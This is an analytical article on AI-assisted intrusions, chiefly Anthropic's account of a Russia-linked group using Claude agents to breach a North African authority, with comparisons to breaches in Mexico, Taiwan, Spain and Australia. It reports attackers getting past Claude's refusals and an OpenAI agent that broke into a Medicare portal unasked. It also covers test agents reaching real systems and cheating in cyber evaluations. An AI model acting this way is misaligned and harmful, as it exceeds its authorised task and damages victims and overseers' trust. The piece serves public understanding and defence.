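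Microsoft's findings give this account some support. Microsoft says the hotel attackers used AI for "a significant portion" of their operations and changed their main Windows malware rapidly. One of their password stealers contained comments explaining each coding decision, including how it avoided particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft thinks the comments and the consistent style may mean AI helped write it. Anthropic assisted the investigation, but Microsoft examined this code itself.

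Microsoft also found signs that people did some of the work. The attackers' control panel could give each operator a separate account, and it let operators browse a victim's files, type commands and take screenshots on demand. The attackers would have had little use for such a panel if they had left everything to AI agents.

### How much ran without a person

Anthropic orders its cases by how autonomously Claude acted. At the low end, people used Claude as an engineering assistant to help them write malware or phishing kits. At the high end, teams of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic places GTG-20006 between these, as a group that had Claude execute operations "with a human making each individual targeting decision".

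If a targeting decision means only the choice of an organisation, a person might have named the North African authority and left an agent to do everything else. If it also includes the choice of each machine inside the network, someone was supervising throughout. Anthropic's remark that Claude moved through networks under the group's direction fits the second reading better but doesn't confirm it.

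Some of the group's work ran without human involvement. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens (temporary passes) before they expired and collected files from victims' cloud storage. An ordinary script could do both of these repetitive tasks, and hackers were scheduling scripts long before language models existed. The malware workflow is better evidence of what the agents could do unattended, because rewriting a program to avoid detection takes some judgement.

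Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. Several of the most serious breaches in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. People whose identity records were stolen suffer the same harm whether a person or an agent copied the records. Autonomy has more effect on how many victims a group can attack at once and how quickly each victim has to respond.

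### The North African intrusion, step by step

The table below lists what Anthropic says about this victim and about the whole campaign. The last column contains inferences, some much weaker than others.

| Step | This victim | The whole campaign | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | An exception to the group's usual interests; no reason given | A person made each targeting decision | A person almost certainly chose or approved the authority, perhaps after an agent's scan had found it |
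| Finding the VPN appliance | Nothing | AI identified remote-access systems and built target lists | AI probably helped, unless the group already knew of the appliance |
| Getting the VPN credentials | The group stole them | AI ran phishing workflows and harvested credentials | Unclear; an agent, a person or an outside supplier could have obtained them |
| Taking over the central account server | The group used the stolen credentials to do it | Claude ran commands and moved through networks under direction | Claude probably ran some of the commands, with a person directing |
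| Copying the data | The group took the credential database, identity records and registry data | AI extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data | AI probably wrote or ran at least part of the export |
| Sorting the data | Nothing | AI organised stolen data | Likely, if the group did anything with the records |
| Keeping access | Nothing | AI registered the group's devices with victims and rebuilt detected malware | No basis for a judgement; Anthropic mentions neither malware nor continued access here |

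AI's role would matter most in the takeover of the account server, because that step usually takes more skill than the others. Anthropic knows what kind of device the credentials opened, which server the group took over and roughly how many records it copied. This level of detail is weak evidence that some of the work passed through Claude. That is the simplest explanation, though Anthropic could also have learned the details from partners or the victim.

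Claude may not have carried out the takeover. A person could have broken in by hand and then given Claude the stolen files to sort, and Anthropic would have seen much the same evidence. The agents could therefore have done anything from sorting files afterwards to running most of the intrusion. Something in the middle of that range seems most likely, given how the group worked elsewhere.

### How much difference AI made

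Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. It says that automation made GTG-20006 faster, but doesn't give a figure for how fast the group worked before. It also says that campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the group's size, because a large saving in labour would be much clearer if three people ran the campaign than if thirty did.

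GTG-20006 is a poor test of CyberScoop's opening claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. A group working for Russian intelligence could presumably find skilled people without AI, and Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard has used device code phishing since August 2024, so the campaign's main way in did not come from the agents. AI might have mattered more if the group was a junior team or a contractor, as its careless mistakes suggest.

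Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) provides better evidence on skill. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The company matched what each user asked Claude to do against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to write malware. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

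The small gap between 16 and 20 suggests that AI lets beginners attempt nearly as many kinds of attack as experts, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Asking Claude for help with a technique counts even if the attack never works, and a beginner might try many techniques because none of them is working. Measuring uplift would also require a comparison with the same people before they had AI, and there isn't one.

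*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a longer account of the study, shows how unusual GTG-20006 is. Most of the 832 banned users wanted help with preparation. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network, and attacks on Active Directory were also rare. Anthropic says specifically that GTG-20006 used Claude to move through networks. That statement is stronger evidence about who took over the North African account server than the figures for all banned users, which alone would suggest that a person did it.

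Users who had AI help with lateral movement averaged 56.4 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all users. The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, and their score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would succeed.

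Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which used Anthropic's data, found little sign that AI was producing new kinds of attack. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. AI mainly let attackers use familiar techniques more often and with less labour.

Justin Hornsby and Anthropic both say that people still have a role in attacks. Hornsby told the Institute for Security Studies that fully automated attacks have not yet arrived, and he said that most intrusions still involve people to some degree. Anthropic describes agents working for days, but says that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. The two may differ on how much an agent can do alone between the choice of a target and the review of the results. A company defending its own network would find that hard to judge, since a command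 from an agent can look the same as one from a person.

### How well AI agents hack in tests

Anthropic says the attackers in its hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious activity in those cases on Fable or Mythos, its more capable models, which have additional safeguards. Blocking the group's access to those models would therefore not have prevented the campaign. Anthropic gives no version numbers, so published tests give only a rough idea of what the group's models could do.

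In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues came closest to an independent measurement of how much AI helps attackers. They recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems by breaking into them with permission, and paired those with similar experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. Each had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network and earned points for security flaws according to their severity.

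The testers with AI averaged 65.95 points, against 26.75 for those without. All 40 broke into the outer part of the network, but more relevant to this case, 65% of those with AI went on to find flaws in the internal systems, compared with 15% of the others. The agent running alone scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, by finding flaws in the part of the network it could already reach, but it never got into the internal systems.

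The AI group's success also took a lot of supervision. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 human interventions among the 20 testers who had AI, or about one per tester every eight or nine minutes. In nearly half of these, the tester told the agent what to do next. The largest share, 31%, came when testers had a foothold and were trying to extend it, the stage at which GTG-20006 took over the account server. If GTG-20006's agents needed similar help, "under the actor's direction" may mean that a person intervened often.

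These results may overstate how much AI helps an expert. A tester without AI got the highest score, 158, and GTG-20006 may have people that skilled. But its members had much longer than eight hours to learn to use their agents, and could reuse their skills on one victim after another.

Agents also strayed from their targets. Testers with AI made 505 attempts on systems they had no permission to attack, compared with eight by testers without AI, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Spies don't work within permitted limits, but stray attempts still make an intrusion easier to notice and could also lead to victims that nobody had planned to target.

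*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI systems could attack real web applications and simulated company networks, with 156 internal machines, without human help. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex coding tool, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. On networks with defences, the agents disguised some attacks but also set off alarms and fell for honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract intruders. Liu and colleagues concluded in June that such systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

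The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs an exercise called The Last Ones, in which an agent that already has access to a simulated company network must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

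GPT-5.5 did well in one set of tests and failed most of the other, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues included defences in some of their networks, while AISI's networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. The budgets also differed, and AISI found that agents get further when they can run for longer. AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of its scores may be too high.

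In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Results from the first half of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the limits of agents at the end of June, and a worse one to their limits now.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more useful for judging what GTG-20006 had at the time. In AISI's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, these models got only part of the way through The Last Ones, at about $85 a run. An Opus agent working alone would therefore have been cheap to try but unreliable for taking over a whole network. The group also had people to help when an agent got stuck, and its stolen VPN login took the intruders past the outer barrier that had stopped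 Yu and colleagues' unaided agent. With that login, an experienced person and an Opus model could plausibly have done the rest together, especially if nobody at the authority was watching.

The group may no longer need Claude for such work. GLM-5.2, a model released in June that anyone can download and run privately, got as far as Opus 4.5 in the same exercise, at about $46 a run. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Anthropic can ban an account, but no company can withdraw a model once the group has downloaded it.

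## How strong the evidence is

Security firms usually investigate a breach from inside the victim's network, where they read logs and examine infected machines. In the North African intrusion, Anthropic could instead see what the intruders did with Claude, which may have been most of the attack or only the sorting of files afterwards.

### What an AI company can see

Claude runs on remote servers, so at each step Claude Code sends text to the model over the internet and receives text back. This text includes the user's instructions, the commands the model generates (tool calls) and their output. If an agent lists the files on a hacked server, the list goes to Claude too. A company that keeps this traffic can reconstruct much of an attack, partly from the attacker's own instructions.

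The timing and volume of the traffic are also useful. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a group that it linked to the Chinese state. It cited the large difference between the amounts of data going in and text coming out as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen files. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

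Anthropic can't see commands that a person types, or anything the attackers do with another company's model. It may also miss the theft itself. If an agent writes a script that copies a database straight to the attackers' server, Anthropic would see the script and perhaps a completion message, but none of the records. It also doesn't have the victim's logs, which might show that defenders cut the connection halfway through the transfer. Once the attackers have the files, Anthropic learns what they do with them only if they bring the files back to Claude.

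Some of what Anthropic sees may also be false. The Chinese group told Claude that it worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings in that campaign and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. A database server's reply is therefore much better evidence than Claude's summary of it. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from that case, so they had to guard against the same mistakes. Anthropic doesn't say how they checked the results.

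### Which claims about the authority are strongest

Anthropic is most likely to be right about what kind of organisation the victim was. Machine names, internet addresses and the records would point to the owner, and an agent working on the network or the files would almost certainly have read some of them.

The takeover of the central account server is harder to judge. If Claude ran the commands, the server's responses would have shown whether they worked. If a person took over the server by hand and told Claude later, Anthropic had only that person's word. An operator has little reason to lie about a success to the software they are using, but could be mistaken about how much control they had.

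The figures of 300,000 identity records and half a million companies could have come from a database count, which would be reliable for the number of entries but might include duplicates or test records. They would be less certain if they came from a summary by Claude or from the group's own notes. Anthropic rounds the figures, so readers can't infer the source from them.

The weakest detail is probably the word "full" in "full credential database". To verify it, Anthropic would have to know how much data the authority held. Someone who controls an account server can normally copy every account on it, so "full" may reasonably describe the logins. It is less convincing if it also refers to the identity records, which are too few to cover the population of any North African country.

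The VPN credentials may have been stolen before Claude was involved. Anthropic could have seen the group use a working login and inferred that it was stolen.

Anthropic sometimes makes clear that it is repeating an attacker's claim. It writes that one group "claimed" it could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes, and that a hacker "claimed" to have collected rewards for reporting security flaws to companies he had extorted. It describes the North African breach without that qualification, which is a modest reason to think it had better evidence than an operator's word. However, Anthropic said it had validated a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets in the Chinese case, and it makes no similar statement about the North African breach.

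The breach very probably happened, and the figures are probably about right as counts of entries. But this judgement depends a good deal on trusting Anthropic's investigators, because nobody outside the company can examine what they saw.

### No outside confirmation

As of early December 2026, no North African government, security agency or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the breach. News coverage in English, French and Arabic contains no such statement. CyberScoop and Whitehead only repeat Anthropic's figures.

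The silence of governments in the region is only weak evidence against the breach. Anthropic did not name the country, so each government can ignore the story, and a denial would only draw attention to its neighbours. Governments often keep quiet about espionage, and the one concerned may not know it was the victim.

The findings that Microsoft published on the hotel attackers support only Anthropic's account of the wider campaign.

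The authority could settle most of the doubt by comparing Anthropic's account with its own VPN and server logs. If the data surfaced, an outside researcher could also test the account by checking a sample of the records against the public company registry. The published indicators of compromise might help a government that suspects it was the victim search its logs for the group's internet addresses and malware. But Anthropic doesn't say which indicators, if any, come from this intrusion, and attackers often change addresses, so a search that found nothing would not rule out a breach.

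### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Critics had already accused Anthropic of asking for too much trust. In its 13-page report on the Chinese group, Anthropic said that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The report contained no indicators of compromise.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that without them, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them too. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told his LinkedIn followers that the report gave them nothing to act on, and that the attackers used standard techniques that existing products could detect.

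Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This probably helped the largest defenders, and through them many of their customers. It would have helped a government agency in a smaller country with no such agreement less, and the North African authority may have been in roughly that position.

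Other critics doubted the account of what the AI had done. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in or where the model had made things up. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Klein's own description partly supported her doubts. He said people built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved from scanning to attacking. He still thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

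The harshest critics questioned whether the report was credible. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn complained that little of the information was verifiable. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. It is fair to ask the same about Russian spies, since using Claude lets an American company see their work. They may have judged that Claude was the best tool available and that Anthropic would take a while to notice.

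Anthropic's 2026 report addresses the complaint about indicators by publishing them for several groups, including GTG-20006. It also names much of the malware and some of the public tools the attackers used. The report has 37 pages on hacking, but these are divided among several groups.

Anthropic's report provides only some of what Easterly wanted. The company now separates the stages of GTG-20006's work, ranks its cases by autonomy and lists skills that attackers wrote for their agents. But its account of GTG-20006 has no sample prompts, no count of how often people intervened and no mention of Claude getting anything wrong. Anthropic disclosed more about Claude's mistakes in its 2025 report. It seems unlikely that the model has stopped making them, and knowing how often it failed would help readers judge how much it contributed.

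The improvement is small for the North African breach. Only three sentences and a passing mention in a list of targets cover the breach, so an outside expert has almost nothing to test, however detailed the surrounding text is.

### How experts received the 2026 report

In September, Martin wrote in The Record that security experts had largely applauded the new report, but that it lacked broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic was detecting. Readers can't tell whether GTG-20006 was one of a few state-linked groups using Claude or one of hundreds. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied don't settle this, because they were only a selection. Even a full count would cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught.

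Martin quotes one expert, David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google. He predicted that some journalists would report that criminals and spies had used Claude, but would not mention that the public knew this only because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that if nobody rewards companies for disclosing misuse or requires them to do so, "they'll stop". Agranovich has spent years in the same line of work as Anthropic's investigators, so his sympathy is unsurprising, but he has a point, because a company that never looked for misuse would have no embarrassing findings to publish.

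### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic has something to gain from these reports. Describing how spies automate their work with Claude also shows how capable Claude is. The company used its 2025 report to argue that defenders should adopt AI, which it sells. In its 2026 report, it accused seven Chinese labs, some of them its competitors, of copying Claude's abilities.

In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and said that Anthropic was frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so he was not neutral. Still, The Stack recalls a case in which Anthropic did exaggerate. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that Opus seemed to have invented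 both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix.

Anthropic also risked hurting its business by telling customers, and every government that might buy from it, that a group it links to Russian espionage had used its product to steal from a state agency. Inventing a victim would be a serious risk too, since Anthropic's partners and the authorities who received its intelligence might find out.

Anthropic has the most reason to exaggerate how much AI did and to play down its own failures. For example, its statement that it found no malicious hacking on its newest and most heavily protected models deserves more caution, since only Anthropic could have looked. It has much less reason to exaggerate the North African theft, which it describes without mentioning AI or drawing any lesson. The breach is therefore easier to believe than the idea that AI agents made it possible.

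### What Anthropic did and what a ban can't do

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, shared intelligence "where appropriate", and used what it learned from each case to improve its safeguards. It reports banning the accounts of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and of a Chinese-speaking group, but gives only the general statement for GTG-20006. It almost certainly banned GTG-20006's accounts too, but it doesn't say when, or how long the group had been using Claude by then.

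Detecting an attack and banning the accounts behind it takes time. In the Chinese case, Anthropic detected the campaign only after sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The North African intruders got the data out, so any action Anthropic took came too late to prevent the theft.

A banned group can also return under another identity. Some of the propaganda operators in the 2026 report concealed who they were with foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and third-party services that masked their internet addresses. Others, instead of opening an account, steal an API key, a string of characters that lets software use Claude and bills the customer it belongs to. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the real owners. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen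 key for about three weeks. Anthropic can't treat a stolen key's owner as a criminal, and the thief may have several more keys by the time it disables that one.

Ordinary users' accounts are vulnerable too. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Merci, Anthropic, vraiment »*, reports that Anthropic logged out a user after detecting a wave of hijacked Claude sessions, which thieves were exploiting through a parallel market. Logging the user out ends the stolen session, but Anthropic describes malware that stays on the victim's device and steals the next one. The company does not say whether GTG-20006 used stolen access.

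The group could also switch to another model and keep the skills it wrote for Claude Code, which a different agent could follow with some changes. Microsoft thanked both OpenAI and Anthropic for help with its investigation, so the group may already have been using more than one company's models, though Microsoft doesn't say what OpenAI contributed.

A ban can still be worthwhile because it delays the group, and the investigation behind it produced indicators that other defenders can now use. But a ban can't recover the stolen records, and only the authority can change passwords that still work, so a prompt warning would have been more useful to the authority than the ban.

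## Other breaches involving AI agents

AI agents were also involved in breaches in Mexico, Taiwan, Spain and Australia that became public in 2026. In Mexico, Taiwan and Spain, attackers used the agents as tools, as GTG-20006 did. In Australia, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government health statistics service, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

When an attacker directs the agents, investigators can look for a person with a motive, and an AI company can ban that person's account. If an agent breaks in without being directed to, there is no attacker to find or ban, so the company running the agent has to find the break-in, warn the victim and stop it from happening again.

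### Mexico

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the Mexican breaches while testing new ways to monitor hackers online. It found publicly accessible evidence of the attack, including long conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the research, the attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish. Claude looked for weaknesses in government networks, wrote scripts to exploit them and ran thousands of commands on government computers. It refused some requests, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards.

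Gambit says the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, for example to work out which credentials opened which systems. OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts it identified as breaking its rules. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI missed some of the requests or saw nothing wrong with them.

ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reports that the attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code. Since the attack involved thousands of commands, this suggests that a person stepped in often after choosing a victim, perhaps every few commands. But according to Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, the AI-written reports also specified which internal targets the operator should attack next. The attacker also asked Claude where else to find government identities, so some agencies may have become victims because Claude suggested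 them. An agent could similarly have suggested the North African authority to GTG-20006, even though a person made the final decision.

The best account of what Claude did on its own comes from the breach of Monterrey's water utility. The industrial security firm Dragos helped Gambit investigate this part and examined more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. After the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026, Claude explored it and found a server connected to the industrial equipment. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

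Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for the attacker to use after breaking in, and kept revising it as parts failed. Some modules harvested credentials or searched Active Directory. This makes it more plausible that Claude helped take over the central account server in North Africa.

Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. The number of taxpayer records exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, says the figure covers "individuals and entities", which would explain part of the difference. Old or duplicate entries may explain more.

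Other details changed as Gambit learned more. Early accounts described a single unknown user, about a month of activity and, according to ThaiCERT, at least ten affected bodies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* later reported a small group, two and a half months of activity and nine affected agencies, and added 15.5 million vehicle registry records to the list of stolen data. Such corrections are normal after a first report and are a reason for some caution about the North African figures, which nobody has revised or added to since September.

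Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI also banned accounts. The bans are good evidence that the attacker used the two companies' models, but not that the data left the agencies. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. A federal ministry opened investigations, partly to find out whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their logins.

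Gambit had something to gain from attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. Dragos supports Gambit's account of the water utility but worked from the same recovered material. The attacker almost certainly got into some of these networks, but the amount taken from each agency is much less certain. The agencies are best placed to check it.

### Taiwan

In August 2026, Dream, a security firm that works with governments, described a four-day intrusion into an Asian government it did not name. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs soon confirmed that attackers had used AI against its agencies in July. The ministry said the attacks came from overseas and that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

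*Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes 12 waves of attack, with up to eight agents working in parallel. Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files that the operation generated. The attackers built the system from publicly available AI models and open-source agent software. If they ran the models on their own machines, no AI company could have watched the attack the way Anthropic watched GTG-20006.

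The agents began with one government web portal and mapped 21 connected systems from information it gave to any visitor. They found several ways in. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), developers had left active test pages that logged in anyone who asked, and one service accepted forged login tokens. The agents also guessed the passwords of 85 employees, which followed patterns based on staff numbers.

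Of those 85 accounts, 84 also gave access to internal systems without a further check, because those systems accepted the government's shared login. The North African intruders went further and controlled the account server. The attackers in the Taiwan breach took a full user database and more than 2,500 personnel records. This shows that one intrusion can produce both logins and personal records, which slightly supports the view that Anthropic described several thefts in one sentence.

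It is less clear whether the campaign breached organisations beyond the first group of systems. Lagonsin says it "moved into connected organisations", including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld says only that the agents scanned such organisations for the same weaknesses. A scan is not a breach, so more evidence is needed before counting all of these organisations as victims.

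The agents needed far less guidance than Claude did in Mexico. They changed tactics when something blocked them, and between waves they looked for new techniques in vulnerability databases and published research. They also checked one another's findings and discarded seven false alarms, including a suspected database flaw that turned out to be a slow email server.

Even so, people started and shaped the operation. In Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, calls it "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets, set the objectives and built the system. Tenable, also a security company, uses the same term. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, Taiwan's government described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. This suggests people may have done more than Dream's archive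 shows.

The ministry confirmed the attack, so there is little doubt that it happened. The detailed figures and the evidence about who was responsible come from Dream. Dream found internal notes in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but did not link the campaign to any state or known group. Tenable considers a contractor or a patriotic hacker most likely but does not rule out the Chinese state. In the GTG-20006 case, by contrast, three large companies have given evidence about the group, but hardly anyone has described the North African breach.

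### Spain

Of these cases, the Spanish one is closest to the North African breach in how few details have been published. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, said it had received its first notification of a breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in and explored an application until it found a flaw, which it used to change personal data and access invoices (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*).

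*La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that, according to the notification, a third party used the agent. Someone therefore seems to have directed the attack, with the agent choosing its own steps once inside the application. Markovic's description of the agent as "acting on its own" could give the impression that nobody sent it.

The victim is a company, and neither it nor the attacker has been publicly named, according to Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026). The AI model is also unidentified, though El Imparcial's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* describes it as well known. It isn't clear how the company recognised the intruder as an AI agent, which can be difficult to do from logs alone. Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director, warned that the information came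 from the victim's notification and needed further analysis.

Of the five cases, only Spain's involves reported changes to people's records. Copying someone's data may not harm them immediately, but a wrong entry can lead to a wrong bill or decision as soon as somebody relies on it. Anthropic mentions only copying in the North African case. An intruder who controlled the central account server there could probably have altered records too, so the authority would need to check for changes as well as theft.

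### Australia

The Australian agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI was testing how well its models answered questions, and had this one research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

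The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through a public page for requesting reports, so it needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

People had given the agent the goal, tools and internet access that made the break-in possible, but nobody directed it to break in. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that the company's models "took actions we did not intend". In CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), the research lab Transluce describes similar behaviour during other ordinary web searches, in which agents that could not find an answer by normal means tried to exploit websites that might hold it. These attempts,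 against two American sites and the same Australian health institute, all failed.

During hacking tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake connected a test to the internet. Those agents were supposed to hack other targets, whereas the Australian agent was supposed to look up statistics. Its behaviour is therefore harder for its owner to anticipate and for a victim to explain.

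The distinction between directed and undirected agents is not always clear. In the breach of the Mexican water utility, an attacker sent Claude into the network, but Claude picked out the industrial server without being specifically asked to. The attacker is still responsible for that choice. However, an investigator who infers the attacker's motive from every target could be misled, because the agent may have chosen some of them. The same caution applies to guesses about why GTG-20006 wanted company data.

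OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

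The delay is relevant to the North African case because, even if Anthropic warned the right country, the message could have reached the wrong inbox or an official who didn't understand its importance. Dream says it notified the governments affected by its case through national computer emergency response channels, which exist for such warnings and are more likely to reach someone who can act on them.

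Of the five cases, Australia's is the best confirmed. OpenAI admitted it, and Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Defence minister Richard Marles went further, saying that nobody had compromised the system "in any way". His claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, because an outsider who can run instructions on a server and create files there has compromised it, even if the harm was minor.

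### Which breach came first

Albanese called the Medicare incident the first known case of AI hacking a government network. If that includes people using AI to attack one, he was wrong by at least six months. The Mexican breaches began in December 2025, and Gambit made them public in February. Anthropic had also published its description of the North African breach 13 days before he spoke.

The Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 may include an even earlier case. Its targets included government agencies, and if any of its few successful intrusions was into a government, it came before the Mexican ones.

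Albanese's claim is much stronger if it means an agent that broke into a government system without anyone directing it to. No public example earlier than the Medicare case seems to exist. One could easily turn up, though, because OpenAI and Transluce were still finding old incidents in September, and an agent that leaves no obvious damage may escape notice for months.

SecureWorld calls the Taiwan case the first confirmed "fully autonomous" AI attack on a government, which doesn't fit well with an operation for which people chose the targets. The OpenAI agent, which chose its own target, also broke in about two weeks earlier, although the public heard about Taiwan first. Lagonsin reports Dream's more careful claim that the case appears to be "one of the first". Taiwan is probably the first publicly documented case in which agents ran most steps of an attacker's campaign against a government.

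The attack on Taiwan was not the first AI-driven attack on a government to be reported. The one on Mexico had been in the news nearly six months before. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd overlooked it when he told SecureWorld that Taiwan's was not the first such attack but "the first one we've heard about".

The AEPD's claim is the easiest to accept because it covers only the notifications the agency has received, not breaches that companies failed to notice or recognise as the work of an agent. The victim was not a government.

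Anthropic gives no date for the North African breach and doesn't call it a first, so its place in this order is unknown. Even if it happened in December 2025, it would have coincided roughly with the start of the Mexican campaign.

### The five cases compared

Intruders whose agents worked more independently did not steal more data. The Mexican attacker, who kept prompting Claude, reportedly took 195 million taxpayer records, while the far more independent agents in Taiwan took a few thousand personnel records. The amount depended more on which systems the intruders reached and what those systems held. The large number of records taken in North Africa is therefore not evidence that the agents there worked with little supervision.

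In the other cases, agents got in through weak passwords, programming flaws and careless settings, all ordinary weaknesses that a person could have exploited. The North African breach differed slightly because the intruders already had stolen credentials, so they may not have needed an agent to find a weakness.

| Case | Who directed the agents | How they got in | What the agents did alone | Data taken or changed | Who confirmed it |
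|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa, between December 2025 and August 2026 | GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage | Stolen VPN credentials | Not public for this victim | A credential database, more than 300,000 identity records, and registry data on more than 500,000 companies | Anthropic only |
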